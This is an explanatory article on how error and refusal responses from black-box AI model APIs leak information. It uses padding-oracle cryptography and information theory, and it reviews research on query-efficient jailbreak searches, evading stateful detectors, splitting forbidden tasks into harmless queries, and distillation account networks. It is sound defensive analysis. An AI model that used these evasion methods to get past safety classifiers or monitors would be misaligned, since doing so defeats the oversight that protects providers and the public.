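# Preventing information leaks from error and refusal responses in black-box access to AI models

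## What an attacker learns from a refusal or an error

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue text, which lets it answer requests. Most users send requests to a model running on the provider's machines and read the replies. Security researchers call this black-box access. According to *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on defending such models against misuse, an attacker with this access can submit any text and observe the final outcome, but cannot see the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its intermediate states or the workings of the safety checks around it.

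A refusal is any reply in which the system declines a request, whether the model wrote it or a separate check imposed it. It withholds the forbidden answer, but the person who asked still learns that this request, in this wording, did not get through, and often learns why. A system is an error oracle when its errors or refusals answer a yes-or-no question that the attacker had no other way to answer. The word "oracle" comes from cryptography, where it means a device that answers questions about a secret without revealing the secret itself. Cryptography also has the best-understood example of how much someone can learn from a series of yes-or-no replies.

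### The path of one request

The provider of a commercial model can reject a prompt before any model runs. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* describes a safety identifier, a label that an application attaches to each end user's requests. After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the identifier, and later GPT-5 requests that use it return an "identifier blocked" error. A request that fails ordinary validation also returns an error. At Anthropic, this error has a 400 code, the usual web code for a faulty request, according to the company's *Handle streaming refusals*.

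A prompt that gets past this goes to a safeguard classifier, a separate model that flags disallowed requests or answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind that Anthropic built. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer together with the prompt as the main model writes it, a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time. A detector that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second detector that uses more, so a flag from the first is not yet a refusal. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic went on to the second detector.

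When the prompt itself is rejected, the response depends on the provider. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, the call fails with a 400 error. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows a sample reply with status 200 (success), no content, a stop reason of "refusal" and a sentence of explanation. Such replies usually also include a policy category, such as "cyber" or "bio".

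If the prompt passes, the model may still decline in its own words. That reply arrives as ordinary text, with no field marking it as a refusal, so the user has to read it to recognize it as one.

The latest stage at which a system can refuse is while it is answering. If the text is streamed, the user may see it stop partway. Microsoft ends the stream at the flagged segment and gives "content_filter" as the finish reason, while Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. OpenAI may interrupt a stream with a "cyber_policy" error. Other designs withhold the text until the checks are complete. In *DoubtProbe*, the model and the defence process the request at the same time, and a buffer holds the answer until the defence has decided. OpenAI does something similar for users it suspects of a violation. It delays the stream while it runs more checks, and if those checks fail, the user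 sees no tokens.

Some providers then offer a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request. Anthropic includes in the response the name of the model that wrote it and the category that triggered the fallback. Rate limits and overloaded servers do not trigger a fallback. The developer receives those errors unchanged, so they can be distinguished from a refusal. When Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered and the response includes an error object that records this.

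Developers need all this detail to handle declined requests sensibly, but it also means that current refusals contain more information than a bare "no".

### A secret recovered from yes and no

*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that an attacker can decrypt messages by repeatedly querying a server that reveals only whether a decrypted message is well formed. Bleichenbacher had used a similar leak in 1998 against RSA, another type of encryption. Vaudenay's attack needs far fewer queries and is short enough to follow in full.

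Block ciphers encrypt data in pieces of a fixed size, commonly 16 bytes. A message rarely fills its last block, so the sender pads it. One missing byte becomes a byte of value 1, two missing bytes become two bytes of value 2, and so on. The receiver decrypts, checks that the ending has this form, and strips it off. In the scheme called cipher block chaining (CBC), the sender also mixes each block of plaintext with the block of ciphertext before it, so that decryption works like this:

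$$x_i = C^{-1}(y_i) \oplus y_{i-1}$$

Here $y_i$ is a block of ciphertext, $x_i$ the corresponding plaintext, and $C^{-1}$ decryption, which needs the secret key. The sign $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Applying it twice with the same number returns the original value.

The attacker has captured a block $y$ but has no key, so the sixteen bytes of $a = C^{-1}(y)$ are unknown. These bytes stay the same across queries. The attacker chooses a block $r$, puts it in front of $y$, and sends the pair. The server computes $a \oplus r$, checks the ending, and either accepts it or returns an error.

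The attacker begins with the last byte of $r$ and tries one value after another until the server accepts. Acceptance nearly always means that $a \oplus r$ ends in 1. If the server accepts at the value 90, the last byte of $a$ is $90 \oplus 1 = 91$. If the ciphertext block that originally preceded $y$ ended in 48, the plaintext byte is $91 \oplus 48 = 107$, which is the letter k.

Once the attacker knows that byte, they set the last byte of $r$ to $91 \oplus 2 = 89$, so that it decrypts to 2, and try values for the byte before it until the server accepts an ending of 2, 2. They then do the same for 3, 3, 3, and so on to the front of the block. During the search for the last byte, the server may accept a block because it happens to end in 2, 2 rather than in 1. The attacker can detect this by changing the second-to-last byte and querying the server again.

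Each byte has 256 possible values, so a 16-byte block takes at most $16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$ queries. By Vaudenay's formula, the average is half that, or 2,048. There are $2^{128}$ possible blocks, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

The attack takes far fewer than $2^{128}$ guesses because the attacker can solve the block one byte at a time. The padding rule covers only the end of the block, and for a padding of 1 it covers a single byte. Exclusive or works on each byte separately, so the attacker can hold the solved bytes at the values they want while varying the next one. Each acceptance therefore confirms one byte, whatever the unsolved bytes are, and each byte takes up to 256 guesses. If the server accepted a block only when all sixteen bytes were right, the attacker would have to search every combination of byte values, which could take $2^{128}$ guesses.

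The attack works only if the replies have certain features, and Vaudenay checked which protocols of his day had them. WTLS, a security protocol for mobile phones, was the worst. It sent "decryption_failed" warnings unencrypted and usually let the session continue, which gave the attacker a perfect oracle. TLS 1.0, which protected web traffic, also had separate error codes for bad padding and a failed authenticity check. But bad padding ended the session, which made it what Vaudenay called a "bomb oracle". The attacker then has to guess right the first time, with a chance of 1 in 256 for one byte and 1 in 65,536 for two.

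An attacker may still learn something when a system returns a less specific error or no response at all. SSL 3.0, an older protocol, returned the same error for bad padding and failed authentication, and Vaudenay thought it debatable whether the client could still tell them apart. In 2013, the Lucky Thirteen attack did so in TLS by measuring response times. IPSEC, which protects traffic between networks, discarded the bad message and recorded the error in a log. Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could still learn one bit from the lack of a response. He proposed that the receiver verify a message's authenticity before checking its padding.

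### How far the analogy goes

Someone trying to get a forbidden answer out of a language model is in a similar position to a padding-oracle attacker. They can send many requests and use each reply to decide what to try next. A refusal that names a policy category reveals more than a padding error in one respect, because it gives a reason as well as a verdict. Providers also have something like Vaudenay's bomb, since blocking an identifier ends the questioning much as an aborted session did. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories where it has few false alarms.

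But an attacker can't solve a prompt piece by piece, as the padding attack solves bytes. The padding attack relies on an exact, fixed rule that the attacker knows in advance, whereas a safeguard classifier has learned its boundary from examples. Changing one word of a prompt may also alter what all the other words mean, so a solved part may not stay solved. The boundary can also differ between accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, says that accounts assessed as higher risk get a stricter version that refuses a broader range of requests. And for about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's system may send later turns of the conversation directly to the substitute model, so one reply can depend on an earlier one.

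The replies are also noisy. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so a classifier that reads the answer may be given a different text each time the same request is sent. Anthropic tells developers that resending a refused request "usually" leads to another refusal, whereas a padding check gives the same result every time for the same input. Some harmless requests also trigger the classifiers. Noise slows an attacker down but may not stop them, because an automated search can still use a signal that is right only somewhat more often than chance.

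The most important difference seems to be that an attacker querying a model has to judge whether the attack worked. When a server accepts the padding, the attacker has learned a byte and can easily check the occasional ambiguous case. A model's answer may be vague, incomplete or wrong. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise a request and its answer on a set of hard science questions. The model scored 74.2% without a disguise, and 32.3% and 49% with the two disguises. An attacker could get past a filter this way and receive a wrong answer without having the expertise to notice.

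The same researchers needed a graded measure to decide whether their red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) had succeeded. Language models wrote a list of criteria for each question, and a response counted as harmful if it met at least half as many as an unguarded model's response did. An attack was a high-risk vulnerability if it passed this test on more than five of eight questions. Against the older classifiers, red-teamers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or roughly one for every 53,000. Against the final system, Anthropic reported a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Both rates are much worse for an attacker than a guaranteed result in 4,096 queries. The counts depend on the attackers' skill and patience as well as the strength of the classifiers, so they don't measure how much the refusals themselves gave away. An attacker without a research team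 will probably rely on an automated judge to score responses, and it can score them wrongly.

### What the attacker is after

How much a refusal reveals depends on what the attacker wants to know. So far, the attacker has been looking for a request that won't be refused. Each refusal rules out one wording and may hint at a better one. Many different requests might succeed and the attacker needs only one, so there is no single hidden fact to recover.

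An attacker may instead want a secret that the system holds, such as a developer's private instructions, a confidential document, or the model's hidden reasoning. The padding oracle is a much closer analogy for this case, because the secret stays fixed while the questions change. If the system refuses exactly when a guess is close to the secret, the attacker learns from each refusal that the guess was close. Anthropic has a refusal category, "reasoning_extraction", for requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer.

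Attackers usually want to know which safeguard fired as a step toward a further goal. If they can tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the request, they know which of the two is in the way. Current systems openly disclose much of this information. Anthropic uses a different format for each of its three kinds of refusal (a classifier's stop, a validation error and the model's own text), and Microsoft returns an error that indicates which category triggered the filter. The timing of a refusal is also informative, since a stop halfway through an answer implies that the prompt passed its initial check.

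A competitor may also try to copy the model itself by collecting its answers in bulk and training a cheaper model on them, a practice called distillation. Ordinary answers provide most of the training material, and a refusal adds little except an example of what the original model won't answer. The aims can overlap, though. Anthropic tells users of its Claude applications that it charges for early refusals when they come from classifiers for biology, distillation or frontier model development. Its developer documentation lists the charged categories as biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction. "Distillation" and "reasoning extraction" seem to be two names for much the same concern, which would make sense, because a model's hidden reasoning is good material for training a copy.

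### Who is watching

All four of these aims belong to an attacker who sends the requests, and who can choose every word, read every reply in full, and time it. An eavesdropper on the network can only watch another user's traffic. Encryption hides the reply's text, stop reason and category from the eavesdropper, but not the timing and size of the packets. Eavesdroppers usually want to learn something about the user, such as the topic of a conversation or whether the system refused a request.

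Information carried by how a reply is delivered, rather than by what it says, is a side channel. (Vaudenay used the term more broadly, to include the error message itself.) A fallback creates one unintentionally. Anthropic notes that when the first model declines before writing anything, the wait for the first byte of the reply includes the declined attempt. Both observers could in principle measure that wait, but only the person sending the queries can repeat a request to check.

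A defence against an attacker who queries the model may not stop one who eavesdrops on the network, and vice versa. Removing the category from a refusal doesn't hinder an eavesdropper who could never read it, while the person at the other end of the connection can read the response even if the connection is encrypted. Vaudenay's attacker needed both positions, first to capture someone else's message from the network and then to query the server.

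## How much each answer reveals and how it adds up

How much an attacker learns in total depends on how much each reply reveals and how many replies they can collect. Information theory uses bits to measure how much a reply reveals. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

### The leak in one reply

Call the fact that the attacker wants to know $T$, and the reply $Z$. The reply includes everything the attacker can observe, such as the text, the status code and the policy category. Before it arrives, the attacker's uncertainty about $T$ is its entropy, where $p(t)$ is the probability that $T$ has the value $t$:

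$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

If $T$ is a yes-or-no fact, its entropy is one bit when both answers are equally likely, and less when the attacker can already guess which is right. After reading the reply, the attacker usually still has some doubt. The leak per query is the average drop in uncertainty:

$$I(Z;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid Z)$$

Here $H(T \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains, averaged over the possible replies. $I(Z;T)$ is the mutual information between $Z$ and $T$. It is zero if the replies have the same probabilities whatever $T$ is. It can't exceed $H(T)$, because a reply can't remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with.

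Suppose an attacker tries many disguised wordings of a forbidden request, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Let $T$ be whether a given attempt succeeds. Its entropy is

$$0.001 \times \log_2 1000 + 0.999 \times \log_2 \tfrac{1000}{999} \approx 0.0114 \text{ bits}$$

A bare yes or no therefore carries at most 0.0114 bits about success, so it would take almost 90 such replies to add up to one bit. The figure is small because nearly every reply is the "no" that the attacker expected. A "yes" carries about ten bits, but it comes once in a thousand attempts. The leak is smaller still if the reply is unreliable, for example because the model sometimes gives a wrong answer that looks like a success.

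The padding attack did better, with 8 bits in 128 queries on average, or about 0.06 bits per query.

A reply that shows how close an attempt came can reveal much more than one that shows only whether it succeeded. A secret number chosen at random between 1 and 1,000 contains 9.97 bits of information. If the only replies to a guess are "right" and "wrong", the first reply carries 0.0114 bits, and an attacker needs about 500 guesses on average to find the number. If wrong guesses are instead answered with "higher" or "lower", the attacker can start in the middle, where those two replies are almost equally likely, and keep halving the range. Each reply then carries about one bit, and ten guesses are always enough.

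The graded reply reveals more about the number, and so about what to guess next, but no more about whether the current guess is right, since "right" or "wrong" already settles that. A figure for the leak per query means little unless the reader knows which fact $T$ stands for.

### Measurements on language models

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) estimated how much information seven language models leaked and compared this with the number of queries attacks needed. The models were OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini (labelled "GPT-4" in the paper), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. Kaneko and Baldwin tried jailbreaks (prompts meant to get an answer the model should refuse) on all seven. On the OLMo and Llama models, they also tried to extract a hidden system prompt (the developer's private instructions) and to recover articles they had made the model unlearn.

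The researchers compared four levels of disclosure, in which the attacker saw the answer text alone, the text with logits (the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens), the text with the model's visible reasoning, or all three. $T$ was whether the attack succeeded. To estimate $I(Z;T)$, they trained a small network to learn the statistical connection between replies and outcomes. They used three methods that each give a lower bound and kept the highest estimate.

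Attacks that saw only the answer text needed about a thousand queries. Access to logits reduced this to about a hundred, and access to visible reasoning to a few dozen. Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries against the leak, both on logarithmic scales, so a slope of −1 means that doubling the leak halves the number of queries. For attacks that revised each prompt based on earlier replies, the average slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97. For attacks that only paraphrased their starting prompts, the slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26. This contrast is probably the paper's best evidence, because extra information in a reply should help only an attacker who uses it.

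Kaneko and Baldwin write that none of the seven slopes for adaptive attacks differs significantly from −1, but their table lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, below the usual threshold of 0.05. With this many regressions, one such value could easily arise by chance.

Their estimate that logits or visible reasoning add about 0.5 bits per query is harder to explain. $T$ is a yes-or-no fact here, and it has half a bit of entropy only if at least 11% of attempts succeed. At an 11% success rate, an attacker would need about nine attempts on average, even without learning anything from earlier ones. The estimates presumably come from samples in which successes were more common than in a real search, so they seem more useful for comparing levels of disclosure than for measuring absolute amounts.

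The definition of success was also loose. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the response as harmful, and the classifier could flag a vague or mistaken answer on a forbidden subject. The query counts therefore measure how many queries it took to reach an apparent success.

All seven models are now old; the version of gpt-4o-mini dates from July 2024. The attacks also targeted the models without the separate safeguard classifiers that some providers now place around them. The figures of a thousand, a hundred and a few dozen queries are therefore better evidence about the relative effect of disclosure than about how many queries an attack on a current system would take.

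### Checking the theorem

Kaneko and Baldwin also offer a theorem to explain the slope. If $\varepsilon$ is the probability of error that the attacker will tolerate, they claim that any attacker needs at least this many queries:

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

This is false for a yes-or-no fact. If it were true, it would help providers, because a measured leak would guarantee a minimum amount of work for an attacker.

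Suppose $T$ is equally likely to be true or false, and the system refuses exactly when $T$ is true. One query then reveals whether $T$ is true with no error, and leaks one bit. But the theorem requires ten queries for an error of one in a thousand.

The mistake is in the use of Fano's inequality, which connects the uncertainty left after all the replies with the chance of guessing wrong. Write $h(\varepsilon)$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability $\varepsilon$. For a binary $T$ and an error of at most $\varepsilon$ (below one half), the inequality gives

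$$N \cdot I(Z;T) \ge H(T) - h(\varepsilon)$$

The right-hand side is at most $H(T)$, which is at most one bit. The printed proof replaces $h(\varepsilon)$ with $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ as an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. That step is valid, but it gives $N \cdot I(Z;T) \ge H(T) - \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. For any $\varepsilon$ below one half, the right-hand side is then zero or negative, so the inequality holds trivially. The proof then continues as if the right-hand side were $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$.

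The theorem fares better when the secret is long. If the secret is one of $K$ equally likely strings, Fano's inequality gives

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I(Z;T)}$$

This derivation, also in the paper, is sound. For large $K$, the simpler formula follows from it but is far too weak, because the number of queries needed to recover a long secret depends mostly on the secret's length. For a system prompt with 1,000 bits of entropy and an error of one in a thousand, the full bound is $998/I(Z;T)$ queries and the simplified one is about $10/I(Z;T)$.

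### How evidence accumulates

A correct argument, in which the number of queries does grow with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. Kaneko and Baldwin use his sequential probability ratio test for the other half of their proof.

Suppose $T$ stays fixed while the attacker sends queries, and the replies are independent. Replies follow the distribution $p_1$ if $T$ is true and $p_0$ if it is false. After each reply $z$, the attacker adds $\log_2\big(p_1(z)/p_0(z)\big)$ to a running total, which rises if the reply is more likely when $T$ is true and falls if it is more likely when $T$ is false. The attacker stops when the total reaches $\pm\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, and concludes that $T$ is true if the total is positive and false if it is negative. Wald showed that the chance of error is then at most about $\varepsilon$.

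If $T$ is true, each reply moves the total upwards by an average of

$$D(p_1 \| p_0) = \sum_z p_1(z)\,\log_2 \frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z)}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell the two distributions apart. The distance to cover divided by the average step gives the expected number of queries:

$$E[N] \approx \frac{\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{D(p_1 \| p_0)}$$

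When $\varepsilon$ is small, the numerator is almost exactly $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. If $T$ is false, the same formula holds with $p_0$ and $p_1$ exchanged.

Suppose a system refuses a certain question 60% of the time if a confidential document mentions a particular name, and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The divergence between the two cases is about 0.029 bits per answer. An attacker needs roughly 230 queries to determine whether the name appears with a 1% chance of error, 340 for 0.1%, and 460 for 0.01%. Each tenfold reduction in error requires about 115 more queries, so an attacker who can become fairly sure can become almost certain without much more effort.

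The mutual information in this example is 0.0073 bits if both answers were equally likely at the start. Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem implies that reducing the error to 1% would take at least 910 queries, about four times as many as Wald's test actually needs. Kaneko and Baldwin treat the mutual information as the average of the two divergences, which can't be right in general because the mutual information never exceeds one bit for a yes-or-no fact, while the divergence has no upper limit. In the coin-toss case, where a single reply is enough to answer the question, the divergence is infinite.

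When both answers are equally likely and the leak is small, the divergence is about four times the mutual information. The number of queries is then still inversely proportional to the leak, so Wald's test also predicts a slope of −1. The measured slopes can therefore be sound even though the theorem is not. As long as both answers are equally likely, the divergence is at least twice the mutual information for leaks of any size. So $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I(Z;T)$ is a rough upper estimate of the number of queries a well-informed attacker needs, and the formula would not protect a provider who set a query limit just below it.

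An attacker is well-informed only if they know roughly how often the system refuses in each case. The test also suits a fixed secret better than a search for a wording that works, because in the search, whether the attempt succeeds is a separate question for each new wording. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the search takes 1,000 attempts on average, and an attacker who wants a 99% chance of at least one success must plan for about 4,600.

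### Why random noise averages out

A provider can reduce how much each reply leaks by making its replies less reliable, for example by refusing some harmless requests at random and giving harmless answers to some suspicious ones. However, an attacker who can repeat the question recovers most of the hidden information.

Suppose each reply gives the right answer to the attacker's yes-or-no question only 60% of the time. A single reply is weak evidence, but an attacker who asks 100 times and goes with the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. With 400 repetitions, the error rate falls below one in 10,000. The average lead of right answers over wrong ones grows in proportion to the number of queries, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so enough queries will reveal any consistent difference, however small.

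Noise in the replies forces an attacker to make more queries. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the attacker's edge over chance, so if replies are right 55% of the time instead of 60%, the edge halves and the attacker needs about four times as many. But the provider then has to make nearly half its replies wrong, which honest users would notice long before the noise stopped an automated search. Random delays added to response times also average out over many queries.

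The noise is more effective if it stays the same when a request is repeated. A provider could store its random decision for each request and reuse it, so that resending the request would reveal nothing new. The attacker would then have to reword the question and average the results, which works only if the rewordings receive different noise but have the same underlying answer.

Attackers already routinely average answers. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes attacks on image classifiers that combine the verdicts on many random variations of a picture into one estimate of which way to change it. The estimate can be useful even if no single verdict is informative on its own.

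The randomness in how a language model picks its words differs from noise that a provider adds to a verdict. When Kaneko and Baldwin lowered the temperature, a setting that controls this randomness, from 1.0 to 0.3, the leak fell and attacks needed more queries. They suggest that more varied output exposes more of what the model has stored. Attackers may also benefit simply because each repetition of a request produces a new answer, and one answer may contain what the others did not.

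### Limiting and pricing queries

If a provider can't reduce the leak per reply any further, it can limit the number of replies. The correct form of Fano's inequality shows how much protection a given limit provides. In the example of the confidential document, 50 replies leak at most $50 \times 0.0073 = 0.365$ bits, so an attacker will still guess wrong at least 16% of the time, however cleverly they combine the replies. At 500 replies, the total could exceed the one bit that the attacker is missing, so the inequality no longer guarantees a minimum error rate.

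The limit has to apply to the total number of queries, because a limit on speed alone would only delay an attacker. At ten queries a minute, an attacker would need only 34 minutes to collect the 340 replies required for an error of 0.1%.

A safe limit on total leakage is harder to set when an attacker is searching for ways past a safeguard classifier, because even a poor signal can be enough. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, for the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that an automated search could get past the strongest deployed safeguards using only whether each request was flagged. The search set off many flags, which calls for monitoring across batches of requests.

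Those flags are what a provider can make expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that counting all queries alike misjudges the cost of an attack on a system that looks for bad content. An accepted query costs the attacker very little, while a flagged one may lead to a slower service, a suspension or a ban. They write the total as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

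where $c_0$ is the small basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the much larger extra cost of a flag. By this measure, the attacks that existed in 2023 were clumsy. On a standard image classifier, half or more of their queries landed in the class that the attacker was trying to avoid. One attack made 1,752 queries, of which 953 would have raised a flag. Another made only 328, but 244 of those would have done so.

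The researchers then showed that attackers could reduce the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The paper's title refers to a puzzle that explains how. A building has 1,000 floors, and an egg breaks if dropped from above some unknown floor. Halving the range with each drop finds the floor in about ten drops but breaks about five eggs. Starting at the bottom and going up one floor at a time breaks only one egg but may take 1,000 drops. If two eggs may be broken, about 63 drops are enough. Every method yields the same ten bits of information, so the first gains two bits per broken egg and the second gains ten.

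Accepted queries reveal information, as refused ones do, and an attacker can choose queries so that acceptances reveal more. Capping refusals therefore doesn't cap the leak unless the provider also limits accepted queries.

Attackers can reduce flagged queries by making more accepted ones, but how much they benefit varies greatly between attacks. One redesigned attack needed less than half as many flagged queries as the original, but two to three times as many accepted ones. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, it needed 79 flagged queries, while the original needed 2.2 times as many. Redesigning a second attack reduced flagged queries by a factor of at most 1.8 and required at least 350 times as many accepted queries. That would be worthwhile only if avoiding one flag were worth making about a thousand ordinary queries, which might well be true if a flag led to an account ban.

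These figures come from images, where an attacker can move in small, measurable steps along a straight line from a picture the filter accepts to one it rejects. Text prompts have no such line between them, so the savings may be quite different for a language model. The cost formula still applies. Anthropic raises $c_{\text{flagged}}$ when it charges for early refusals, and OpenAI raises it when it blocks an identifier.

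### Recognising related queries

An automated search also tends to send many similar requests, and a provider can look for them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and checking whether a sequence looks like an attack in progress. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. If an account's new query is too close, on average, to the 50 most similar ones it has already sent, the system bans the account. The paper also introduced a countermeasure called query blinding, in which the attacker alters each query so that it no longer looks like the others.

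*Blacklight* (2020) found that this detector caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could still succeed. The paper's proposed system, also called Blacklight, keeps one history for all users, so opening more accounts doesn't help. It reduces each image to a set of short fingerprints and rejects a query that shares too many of them with an earlier one. The history fills up, so the system clears it about once a day. Its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each clearing would need about three years to finish the fastest successful attack. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences of this type cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

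Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, later attacked four such systems, three for images and one for malware, and raised the attack success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. They used the defences' own rejections as an error oracle. A system that rejects a query because it resembles an earlier one reveals something about how it measures resemblance, and an attacker can use this to make later queries just different enough to avoid rejection. Feng and colleagues tried several changes to the defences, but their attack still succeeded at a high rate.

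A stricter detector would flag more honest users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which are nearly identical but innocent. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the weakness against adaptive attackers to comparing each new query with past ones individually and applying a fixed threshold. Another approach ignores similarity and counts how many of an account's queries fall close to the classifier's boundary, where an attacker has to search. But an attacker who has got that close has probably almost succeeded.

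### Patterns in conversations

With language models, two requests can serve the same purpose without sharing any words. An attacker can also split a forbidden task into questions that are each harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 difficult biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse. A weak, unguarded model divided each question into parts, sent the parts to a stronger model and assembled the answers. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when asked directly and 50.6% when the questions were split up. Most of the gain comes from replies that aren't refusals, so making refusals less informative would do little to reduce it.

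The researchers then tried to detect these attackers. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An existing safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on the split questions. After training on examples of both, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

Looking at one prompt at a time seems to be part of the difficulty, so Brown and colleagues had the detector consider a user's earlier prompts too. The simplest method, keeping only the latest prompts, fails if the attacker sends enough harmless messages to push the suspicious ones out. They therefore kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from a user's history of up to 400 and had a language model judge the user from those. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76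 to 0.79 with the smaller trained classifier. Mixing in many harmless queries still greatly increased false alarms for every detector they tried.

A score of 0.86 is far too low to justify banning users, because attackers are rare. A better detector might catch 80% of attackers and wrongly flag only 1% of honest users. But if one user in 10,000 is an attacker, fewer than 1% of the users it flags will be attackers. A provider could still use the flags to choose which accounts to examine more closely.

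This method also assumes that the provider can trace all of an attacker's queries to one user. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial proxy services that resell access to its models through networks of fraudulent accounts, which spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and that a new account replaces each one it bans. If Anthropic banned an account after ten refusals, a network of that size could collect 200,000 refusals before it needed any replacements.

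The customers of these networks wanted answers for distillation, but the same accounts could also be used to search for a gap in a safeguard. Large networks also leave traces. Anthropic detected a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of the campaign's traffic to it within 24 hours. A sudden shift like this is much easier to see across many accounts than in the history of any one account.

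A provider can also try to make old replies useless to an attacker, which doesn't require knowing who sent each prompt. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) puts a small model in front of the main one to rewrite incoming prompts. Whenever the main model refuses, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter so that similar prompts are more likely to be refused. The attacker's earlier replies then come from a system that has since changed, which undermines both Wald's test and simple averaging. In one experiment, a score for harmful output under repeated attack fell from 0.67 with no defence to 0.40 with a fixed rewriter and 0.23 with one that kept learning.

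Kaneko and colleagues keep the rewriter from drifting too far by retraining it on a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts and by damping repeated adjustments in the same direction. They also report better answers to harmless questions. But the system treats every refusal as evidence of a harmful prompt, including mistaken ones. An honest user who rephrases a wrongly refused question several times behaves much like an attacker, and could inadvertently train the system to refuse that question more firmly.

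## Making all refusals look the same

Query limits reduce how many replies an attacker can collect. A provider can also reduce what each refusal reveals by using uniform refusals, which have the same observable features whatever caused them.

Write $x$ for the request, $c$ for the cause of the refusal and $Z$ for everything the attacker can observe. Refusals are uniform if, for every request, every possible reply $z$ and every pair of causes $c$ and $c'$,

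$$P(Z = z \mid x, c) = P(Z = z \mid x, c')$$

The reply may still depend on the request. A refusal in French to a request in French reveals nothing, because the attacker already knew the language. The replies may also vary at random, as long as they follow the same distribution for every cause. $Z$ includes the status code, wording, length, delay, token counts, the charge on the bill, and how the system treats the attacker's next request.

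Real systems can only come close to this. The distance between two causes is

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z \big|P(z \mid x, c) - P(z \mid x, c')\big|$$

An attacker who thinks both causes equally likely can guess the right one from a single reply with probability at most $(1+\delta)/2$. That limit is 50%, no better than chance, when $\delta$ is 0, and 55% when $\delta$ is 0.1. Small differences add up over repeated requests, so a $\delta$ that nobody would notice in one reply may still be too large.

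### Three things to hide

The policy category behind a refusal, such as biology or hacking, is the easiest thing to hide. Hiding it mostly involves deleting fields from the reply.

Hiding which layer refused is harder. A refusal can come from the classifier that reads the prompt, the model itself, or the classifier that reads the answer. These layers act at different points, and only the model writes a new refusal each time.

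The hardest thing to hide is that the system refused a request at all, because its reply then has to look like a real answer.

A system that hides only the reason for a refusal and the layer that produced it still shows the attacker whether each request was refused. The automated search by Davies and colleagues used only whether each request was flagged, so removing category names would not have hindered it. Hiding the layer might have made its signal noisier, because refusals from the classifier it was probing would have looked the same as refusals from the model behind it.

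### How cryptographers hide a failure

Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on RSA encryption forced the designers of TLS to deal with the same problem. In older versions of TLS, the client could choose a secret, encrypt it with the server's public key and send it. Both sides then derived their session keys from the secret. The server decrypted the message and checked its format. An attacker who had recorded someone else's encrypted secret could send the server altered copies, learn from its errors which had the right format, and gradually recover the secret.

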